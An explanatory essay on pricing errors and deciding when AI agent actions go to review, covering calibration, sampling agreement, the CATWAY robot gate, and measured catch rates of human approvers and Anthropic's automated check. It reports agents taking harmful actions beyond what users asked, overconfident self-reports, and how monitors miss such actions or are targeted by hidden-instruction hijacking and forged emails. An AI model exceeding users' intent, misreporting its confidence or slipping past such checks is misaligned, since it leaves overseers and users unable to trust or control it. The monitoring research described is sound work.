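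When a harm has no market price, economists estimate what people would pay to avoid it. The best-known result is the value of a statistical life, which a US notice in the Federal Register (2026) defines as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; current version effective March 2026) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20.

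Suppose an agent that schedules elevator maintenance wrongly postpones an inspection, adding a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody dies. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, the expected harm is $142 before counting injuries and repairs. If a review costs $5, the agent's decision should go to a reviewer when the chance that the postponement is wrong exceeds about 3.5%. The U.S. Department of Transportation routinely makes similar calculations, and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists a value for life and injuries alongside one for travel time.

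These official values are open to dispute. In the Federal Register notice, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that valued a child's life at $26 million, twice the value for an adult. The commission now considers the evidence too thin, since the report behind the guidance relied on four studies, and objects that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It also quotes critics who warned that an agency could pick whatever multiple made a desired regulation look worthwhile. A company faces the same temptation if it sets its harm figures after seeing which actions they would send to review, so it should write the figures down first.

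### An experiment priced in minutes

In October 2026, Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer would respond sensibly when the harm from errors and the effort of checking were both expressed in time. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo had made one figure wrong in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time in the companies' filings. Lijo instructed it to count a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours.

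Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, while an escaped error counted as 600 minutes. With c and L both in minutes, the break-even error rate c/L is 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo told the reviewer how often the drafts were wrong and varied that rate.

| Share of drafts with an error | Expected cost of no check | Cost of one lookup | Cost of a full check | What the reviewer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
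| 2% | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked nothing in three of four reviews |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 23 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked everything in 54% of reviews |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes | Checked everything in all reviews |

The reviewer switched between no check and a full check close to the break-even rate. Its hesitation at 5% was reasonable, since the two options had nearly the same expected loss there. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either no figures or all nine. Lijo found that a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. The column for one lookup uses that finding, and shows that a single lookup would have had a slightly lower expected loss at 2% and a clearly lower one at 5%.

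The arithmetic did not prevent losses when the reviewer was given the wrong error rate. Lijo gave the reviewer drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it that only 3% did, which was just below the break-even rate. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. On average, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of expected loss.

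This small experiment tested one model, whose instructions included the values to use, and Lijo says clearly that it shows nothing directly about people. He also assumed the 10 hours, so the 4.5% is only as reliable as that assumption. The experiment does show that a current model can apply such a threshold when someone supplies the numbers.

Older and smaller models needed more help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a person, the share of its decisions that were right under that ratio rose only from 62% to 64%. The share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length before deciding. After training on examples that worked through the calculation, the model made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task that wasn't in the training.

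### When nobody can put a price on the harm

A company that cannot estimate L can still judge whether it is above or below c/p, the harm at which a review pays for itself. This break-even harm is $1,000 for a change to bank details and $10,000 for a deletion. The company can therefore justify reviewing a deletion by agreeing that a lost table would cost more than $10,000, without having to defend the $200,000 estimate.

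The method is most useful for harms like loss of privacy. Suppose the company's agent also emails account statements, and one in 500 goes to the wrong person. At $5 per review, the break-even harm is $2,500. The managers then have to judge whether showing one customer's purchases to a stranger is worse than losing $2,500, which they can discuss without first agreeing on an exact value for the harm.

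Lijo borrows the same idea from health economics, where officials compare treatments by the cost of each extra unit of health. He applies it to an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 finished a difficult task 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but gave a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more often. That works out to 47 minutes saved per extra wrong answer. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that tradeoff.

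Break-even reasoning still requires an estimate of p, the share of statements that are misdirected. If p could be anything from 0.1% to 0.4%, the break-even harm ranges from $5,000 down to $1,250. The company should review the statements if its managers all put the harm above $5,000, and skip review if they all put it below $1,250. If their estimates fall in between, the company would do better to count its misdirected emails than to keep debating the value of privacy.

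### Harms with no common measure

Some people will refuse to answer the question about the $2,500. A statement might reveal that a customer is buying medication for an illness she has told nobody about. These people would say that her loss of privacy and dignity can't be measured on the same scale as a clerk's time, so no number of saved minutes could make up for it, and it is a mistake even to ask for a price. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

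Some evidence suggests that the price people put on harm is unstable. Darapaneni and colleagues cite 2013 work by Alessandro Acquisti and others, in which people wanted about 5.5 times as much money to give up privacy as they would pay to protect it. Suppose the company's customers would pay $1,000 to keep their statements private but would demand $5,500 to reveal them. The break-even harm of $2,500 lies between the two, so whether the company reviewed the statements would depend on how it had worded its survey. Besides, the customer bears the harm while the company saves the time, and an average over both parties conceals this.

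The usual reply, which Horvitz made about LookOut, is that every threshold implies a price anyway. If the company auto-approves statements when one in 500 goes to the wrong person, it is treating each disclosure as a loss of less than $2,500. The same holds for software when nobody has given it a price for errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate eight language models had to be before they stopped handing most cases to a person. Qwen3.5-9B had to be 56% accurate and GPT-5-nano 91%. Qwen3.5-9B therefore behaves as if an error were 2.3 times as bad as a handover, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad.

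The same result shows that the reply proves little. The ratios of 2.3 and 11 describe what the models do, and nobody at either developer need have judged errors to be that many times as bad as handovers. Similarly, the $2,500 is how much the company is prepared to spend on prevention. It doesn't follow that the customer has lost something worth $2,500, or that paying her that amount would make up for the harm.

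For setting thresholds, though, the reply is good enough. A company with a limited number of reviewers has to choose which actions they look at, and refusing to compare the harms only hides that choice. Implied prices also expose inconsistencies. If the company reviews statements with a 0.2% chance of error but auto-approves letters about customers' health with a 1% chance of error, it is treating the first disclosure as worse than $2,500 and the second as less than $500. Even someone who thinks neither disclosure has a price can see that the health disclosure is worse.

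The objection is strongest where a person has a right to a human decision. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of decisions with legal effect on a person under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which in their model need review regardless of cost. The company should leave these decisions out of the c/L calculation and send every one to a reviewer. It can still calculate what this costs. If a $5 review prevents only 50 cents of expected loss, following the rule has a net cost of $4.50 per decision. The company should use that figure to budget for reviewers, not to decide whether to obey the rule.

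## Estimating the chance that an action is wrong

The company's error probabilities are averages for three types of action, so a clerk can't use them to find the one refund in fifty that is wrong. The company needs an estimate for each individual action, which could come from four sources.

| Source of the estimate | What the company needs |
| --- | --- |
| Past error rate for the type of action | A record of past actions, with the mistakes found and counted |
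| The agent's stated confidence | One more question to the agent, and past outcomes to compare with its answers |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Several runs of the same decision, none of which changes anything |
| A separate scoring model | Examples of right and wrong actions from which to fit it |

Past error rates work best for common actions. If a clerk reviews 1,000 refunds and finds 20 wrong, the long-run error rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Even the top of that range is far below the 12.5% threshold, so the company can keep auto-approving refunds as a group. It could also split the record, for example into refunds to new and existing customers, but each group would then have fewer actions to count. There are only 40 changes of bank details a month, so if the company split those, most groups would contain no known mistakes.

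The other three sources can give each action its own score. A scoring model usually learns from examples that people have labelled, and people often disagree about which actions are risky.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if the error probabilities it states match how often the actions turn out to be wrong. For example, if a scoring model gives some of a month's refunds a 5% chance of being wrong, the company should later find that about 5% of those refunds were mistakes.

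| Stated error probability | Refunds | Wrong refunds | Observed error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The model ranks the refunds correctly but understates the chance that the riskiest ones are wrong. If the company trusted the stated figures, it would review nothing, because 5% is below the 12.5% threshold. Using the observed rates instead, it would review the last 50 refunds and save more than the reviews cost. The company can do this without a better model by replacing each stated figure with the observed one, which is called recalibration.

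DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. With a review threshold of 12.5%, a model that understates every error probability by 10 percentage points sends refunds to a clerk only when the true chance of error is above 22.5%. A model that overstates them by 10 points sends the clerk every refund above 2.5%.

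An average can hide such biases. In their tests, GPT-5-mini's behavior implied that it would be right 80% of the time, and it was right 78% of the time. But under particular conditions, its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and 27 points too high on toxic comments. The company should therefore check calibration separately for refunds and bank changes.

Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, averaging 89.3% stated confidence while getting 97.1% right. If Gemini were equally overconfident about refunds, its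 actual error rate of about 16% would justify a review, but the rate of about 2% implied by its stated confidence would not.

Bank changes are harder because their threshold is a 0.02% chance of error, which means 99.98% confidence. If an agent gives its confidence as a whole-number percentage, the company would review every change rated 99% and none rated 100%. If the agent rated all 40 changes in a month at 100% and the usual 0.5% of them were wrong, the company would save $200 in reviews and lose an expected $5,000.

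### How well agents predict their own failures

Agents tend to predict success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
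| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Recalibration can remove most of this gap. For GPT, a simple statistical correction cut the average difference between stated and observed rates from 42 points to 1. But recalibration can't identify which pieces of code are faulty. When one success and one failure were compared at random, GPT's estimate was higher for the success only 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, where guessing would give 50%. After the correction, most of GPT's estimates would be near 35%, which would give a reviewer little help in deciding what to check first. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of review.

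The estimates were slightly better when the agent had seen the task but not yet any code, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewing agent. Telling it to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed attempts that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the price per task. For GPT, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, while for Claude and Gemini it seemed to lower them more for failed attempts.

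Models don't always become less overconfident after failing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of small programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. Some models, including several Claude Sonnet versions, learned to turn down more work and earned more, but every model still predicted success more than half the time. On longer tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

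The direction of the bias can change from one model version to the next. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Opus 5 underestimated its scores most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. A company that corrected Opus 4.8's estimates by subtracting 20 points would have made Opus 5's estimates worse by doing the same.

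Training can improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state, at each step, its chance of finishing its task. The reward was one minus the squared difference between that estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so the agent would get the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the squared difference averages 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%. Training reduced the average gap between stated and observed success rates from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent might warn a company that bank changes requested by email are risky without being able to identify which email is forged.

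Two studies also give some reason to use a separate scoring model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that models' confidence is more closely linked to whether they go on to give or withdraw an answer than to whether the answer is right. An agent may therefore sound sure because it has already decided to act. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate model could look for that evidence without being committed to the original plan.

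### Agreement among repeated samples

The company can ask an agent to make the same decision ten times instead of asking how sure it is. If nine runs approve a refund and one rejects it, the agreement score is 90%. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that the error rate fell steadily as the required level of agreement rose. The runs have to be independent, and they aren't if an early run changes a database that a later one reads. The company should therefore have the agent propose the action ten times and carry it out at most once.

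What the company compares also matters. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents were right 90.2% of the time where repeated runs used nearly the same sequence of tools, and 61.2% where the sequences varied more. Differences in the wording of the final answer, or in details such as search phrases and date formats, had little relation to accuracy. But for a change of bank details, one of those details is the account number, so the company should compare that too.

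Repeated runs can all make the same mistake. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) sorted 94 questions by how often an agent answered correctly over repeated runs. On 21 of them, the agent was right in at most 20% of runs, yet gave the same answer in at least 60%. Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted success or failure before work began on each task. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

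Sethi (2026) notes in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that an agreement score can rank answers well without being a probability, and that even an excellent ranking may not improve the results. In one of his tests, the score separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, but the system that used it to replace doubtful answers made over four times as many model calls and changed no outcomes. Sethi also cites an audit in which agreement was least informative for overconfident frontier models.

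### The CATWAY study

In *CATWAY* (November 2026), Derner combined repeated samples with a scoring model in an approval gate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe. The robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it. Derner assigned a loss to each combination of instruction type and response.

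| Choice | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The unit of loss is one unnecessary question. Derner chose the loss values to express priorities and did not measure them. The gate selects the option with the smallest expected loss.

If an instruction is known to be either clear or unsafe, the gate executes it when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/19 (about 5%), asks when the chance is between 5% and 60%, and refuses when it is above 60%.

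To estimate the probabilities, a language model classifies each instruction ten times. In one further answer, it rates the instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, converts the ten classifications and three ratings into probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and then left it unchanged.

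He tested the gate with three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The test instructions came from households, two new settings (a factory cell and a delivery robot) and TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The table gives the mean loss per instruction.

| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
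| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Prompt that simply asks for a choice | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Agent without a gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

CATWAY had a significantly lower loss in all 18 household comparisons (three alternatives in six configurations), but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in the new settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Against the prompt that states the losses, only 2 of 6 comparisons were significant in the new settings, and 2 of 6 on TRUST-NAV. CATWAY had the benefit of labelled examples, which none of these alternatives had. Outside the household, two simpler gates fitted on the same examples did about as well as CATWAY.

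The gate uses eleven model answers per decision, while the simple prompt uses one. The gate is also more cautious. In the household test, it executed 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, but its true rate of executing such instructions could still be as high as 2.1% at the 95% confidence level. The alternatives rarely executed unsafe instructions either, so the test can't show that CATWAY is safer. The results are also limited because no robot moved, and because Claude drafted the instructions for the new settings and only Derner checked them. Derner also settled on the 120 candidate designs and the rule for choosing among them after seeing test results, although the choice itself used only the household examples set aside for fitting.

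### Why a unanimous vote fails

Derner also tested a gate that used the ten votes without the ratings. Ten votes for "clear" don't prove that an instruction is certainly clear, so this gate adds a small allowance, ν, to the count for each of the four conditions. A condition with n votes then has the probability

(n + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

If all ten votes are for "clear", each of the other three conditions has probability ν/(10 + 4ν). The losses from executing under those conditions add up to 28, so executing has an expected loss of 28ν/(10 + 4ν). Asking has an expected loss of 1. The gate executes if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417, and asks if it is above.

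Since ν is fitted once, the gate treats every unanimous vote for "clear" the same way. Without reasoning, Gemma 4's votes on the household examples were unanimous 98% of the time, and its fitted ν was 0.447. This gave executing an expected loss of 1.06, so the gate asked about every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote. For GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, ν was 0.398 and the expected loss was 0.96, so the gate executed all such instructions. The small difference in ν produced opposite rules, and neither rule took the particular instruction into account.

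Asking a question despite a unanimous "clear" vote from Gemma was reasonable in the household test, where 38 of 199 such votes were wrong. In the new settings, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the gate still triggered a question every time. The gate's mean loss there was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for asking Gemma what to do. The three ratings solve this problem because they can differ between two instructions that both get ten "clear" votes.

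The company would have the same problem if its agent approved nearly every bank change ten times out of ten. All those changes would have the same estimated error probability, so the company would review all of them or none, which it could have decided from the average.

### Telling the model what errors cost

A simpler approach is to state the possible gains and losses in the prompt and let the model decide. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models how many points they would gain or lose on multiple-choice questions. In one version, a wrong answer lost a point while a right answer or a refusal scored zero, so the best policy was never to answer. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the hardest questions. When the same scoring was presented as a gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could apply the scoring rule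 by itself, but often failed to when they also had to work out an answer and judge how likely it was to be right. Splitting these tasks into separate prompts improved scores when wrong answers carried a large penalty.

These models were from 2024, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer ones. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and declining scored 0. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But the models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

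The researchers then compared each stated confidence with the correct threshold in a separate step, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the score of all ten models, but every score was still below the zero that a model would get by never answering. The separate step corrected the decisions, but the stated confidences were still too high.

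Stating the costs has more effect on models that reason before deciding, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found with Qwen3.5-9B. In the same test, GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65% of the time, rising to 76% when it was told the cost ratio and 87% with more reasoning. The prompts also gave the chance of being right. In Derner's tests outside the household, the prompt that states the losses was not significantly worse than CATWAY in four of the six configurations, three of which used reasoning.

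Barkan and colleagues found that models chose contracts roughly rationally, given how likely they thought they were to succeed. The contracts had equal gains and losses, so a model only had to judge whether its chance of success was above one half. A forged bank change is 5,000 times as bad as a review, so a model would have to judge whether its chance of being wrong was above 1 in 5,000. Nobody has shown that a model can judge its own confidence that finely. The company can avoid relying on the model for this comparison by having ordinary software compare a recalibrated p with c/L.

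### Where the estimate is weakest

The more harm a mistake does, the more evidence the company needs before it can stop reviewing. After n actions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which gives Derner's 2.1%. To show that the rate is below c/L, the company needs about 3L/c actions in a row without a mistake. That means about two dozen refunds, which the company handles in a day, but 15,000 bank changes, which would take 31 years.

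No agent will stay the same for 31 years, and a new model version, supplier system or kind of request can make its old record misleading. Derner cites research in which corrections fitted on one kind of task made calibration worse in about a third of the cases when applied to another. The same task can also become harder. Sánchez had six models answer financial questions, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents mixed into a larger collection. All six became less accurate, by 4 to 18 points, although the size of the drop depends partly on how strictly the answers are graded. An error rate measured on tidy test files would therefore be too low for a company with messy records.

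Fraud is different because the error rate depends on what somebody else decides to do. Suppose a gate catches all 142 old forged emails that the company tests it on. If up to 2.1% of forgeries could get through and 0.5% of requests are forged, the expected loss is at most $2.63 per bank change. That is less than the $5 cost of a review, so the company might stop reviewing these changes.

A thief can try different emails until one gets through, then keep sending it to the company. The 2.1% describes old forgeries, not ones written to get past this gate, and the 0.5% will rise once thieves learn the fraud works. Ten votes don't help if all ten runs read the same forged email, and neither does a separate scoring model that reads only that email. The company needs evidence the thief can't forge, such as the supplier's answer when a clerk calls the number already on file. Until it has that, it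 should send every bank change to a reviewer, however confident the agent is.

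## Measuring what a human check catches

The threshold c/L assumes a reviewer who stops every wrong action and no correct ones. To drop that assumption, the company needs two more figures. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct actions that a reviewer stops. The company loses V each time a reviewer stops a correct action.

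Every review still costs c. It saves dL on average if the action is wrong and loses fV on average if it is correct. Review therefore beats auto-approval when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

Solving for p gives the new threshold:

p > (c + fV) / (dL + fV)

With d = 1 and f = 0, this is c/L again. Suppose the company's clerks stop 60% of wrong actions and 6% of correct ones.

| Action | Value of a good action (V) | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, company's clerks | Error probability |
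| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | $5 | 12.5% | 21.8% | 2% |
| Change of bank details | $50 | 0.02% | 0.053% | 0.5% |
| Deletion of a table | $10 | 0.0025% | 0.0047% | 0.05% |

All three decisions stay the same because none was close. But the 50 refunds that the scoring model had flagged, which have an error rate of 20%, are no longer worth reviewing, because the review would cost $262, including the cost of good refunds that clerks reject, and would save $240. If clerks caught fewer than 12.5% of wrong refunds, a $5 review would not pay even for a refund certain to be wrong.

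The formula leaves out the option of refusing. Sending a change of bank details to these clerks costs about $58, of which $50 comes from forgeries they miss. That is less than the $125 for auto-approval but more than the $49.75 for refusing. The clerks would have to catch about two-thirds of the forgeries for review to be the cheapest choice.

### When the reviewer supplies the answer

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* models an imperfect reviewer differently. After review, a fixed share r of the results is still wrong, so review costs c + rL and auto-approval costs pL. Review pays when

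p > r + c/L

When a clerk reads an amount off a scanned invoice and types it in herself, her typing errors don't depend on whether the software read the invoice correctly. If she mistypes 1% of amounts and the software misreads 0.5%, using her entries instead of the software's makes the records less accurate.

At an approval gate, the reviewer can only accept or reject, so she can't turn a correct action into a wrong one. The remaining errors are the ones she missed, p(1 − d), and they become rarer as p falls. The company would therefore make a mistake if it measured r, the error rate after review, on one kind of action and used it for another. Its clerks leave 0.2% of bank changes wrong (40% of 0.5%). If the company also used 0.2% for deletions, it would stop reviewing them, because only 0.05% are wrong before review. But if clerks caught 60% of wrong deletions, review would reduce that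 rate to 0.02%.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, simulated expert review of a program that uses weather and river flow to estimate whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The program alone is right on 92.7% of days. It refers 44% of days to the simulated expert, whose answer replaces its own.

Compared with no review, an expert who is right 95% of the time raises overall accuracy to 93.6%, but one who is right 90% of the time lowers it to 91.3%. The program was already right on 93.05% of the days it handed over, so an expert has to be right more often than that to help.

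Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and the result changes when some mistakes cause larger losses than others. Measuring losses in units of one review, Yu and colleagues count a missed warm day as 100 and a false alarm as 3. Without review, the program's loss is then about 2.6 a day. Even an expert who is right only 70% of the time reduces this to 2.0 by catching some of the missed warm days. But having the program raise the alarm at a lower probability, with no expert, reduces it to 0.6. As with refusing bank changes, a company should compare review with its best automatic policy. The simulated expert errs at random, while real experts probably make more mistakes on the hardest days.

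### A test with 1,053 reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest measurement of d for agent approvals. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran even if approved.

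Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, a $5 review of a change of bank details saves the company $17. At 5%, it saves $6.25, and reviewing a deletion only breaks even. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

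The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own company's database. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false rejection rate, f, which is an input to the formula. Users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, so f is unlikely to be much above 3% there.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted on his weblog that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

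Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### The automated check's own errors

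Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports error rates for an earlier version of the check. The check has two stages. First, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, with a bias toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
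| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

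In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

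Even so, a check with these rates (d = 83%, f = 0.4%) could save the company money. If it cost 2 cents to run, it would save 66 cents per refund at a total cost of about 4 cents, including the cost of wrongly blocking good refunds. The company could then check every refund this way, although human review of refunds never saves more than it costs.

The check has since improved at catching deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded while the check was on. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the effect of the check.

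### Two checks that miss the same things

A company might put a person after the automated check to catch what it misses. The August study shows how much that would add.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people were equally good at spotting every dangerous command, they would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 that the check allowed, or about 16. They stopped 6 (5.2%). People and the check tend to miss the same commands (their errors are correlated), probably because some dangerous commands resemble harmless ones. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it is based on only six cases, but the true figure is probably below 11%.

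For a change of bank details, the check would reduce the expected loss from $125 to about $13.77. A person who catches 5.2% of what the check misses saves another $0.71, far less than the $5 review costs. The company is using figures for shell commands, and forged emails may be easier or harder to spot.

If the company assumed independent errors, it would estimate the saving at $1.87 and still skip the review. But if one supplier sent much larger invoices, so that a forged change would cost $100,000, the same assumption would give a saving of $7.48, and a review would seem justified. Using the measured overlap would give a saving of only $2.85, which is too little to justify a review.

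Adding the check to an existing human review is far more valuable. The check caught 800 of the 910 commands that people approved, or 88%. At that rate, it would save about $95 on a change of bank details.

A person can still be worth adding if she calls the supplier instead of rereading the email. If a call costs $9 and exposes 90% of the forgeries that got past the check, it saves $12.39.

### A second human reviewer

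Two people can also share blind spots. Engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how often a second person repeats the first one's mistake. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails given that the first one did. For high dependence, that chance is (1 + N)/2, where N is the second person's failure rate when working alone.

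The table applies the five equations to two clerks who would each miss 40% of forged bank changes when working alone.

| Dependence | Chance that the second clerk fails after the first | Second clerk misses | Both miss | Saving from the second review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 40% | 16% | $30.00 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 43% | 17% | $28.50 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 49% | 19% | $25.71 |
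| High | (1 + N)/2 | 70% | 28% | $15.00 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% | $0.00 |

A second $5 review is worth its cost at every level of dependence except complete dependence. High dependence halves the second clerk's detection rate. In Anthropic's study, the detection rate fell by more than half, from 13.6% to 5.2%, so the person and the software were at least as dependent as two people at the "high" level.

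Choosing a level is mostly a matter of judgment. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, criticize how the original values were assigned. The company should at least make its two clerks less dependent on each other by hiding the first clerk's decision from the second. A clerk who sees that a colleague has already approved a change has a reason to look less closely.

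Adding more AI reviewers runs into the same limit. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that were checking facts, mathematics, code and truthfulness. Repeated votes by one model were nearly identical, and models from different families still had an average error correlation of about 0.6.

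When models' errors are correlated, a majority vote has a minimum error rate that no number of extra voters can remove. By one formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14% of the time. With independent errors, the figure would be zero.

### Rare mistakes and machine suggestions

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in a bag X-ray. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets fell from 50% of the images to 1%. The effect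 also occurs in trained professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected.

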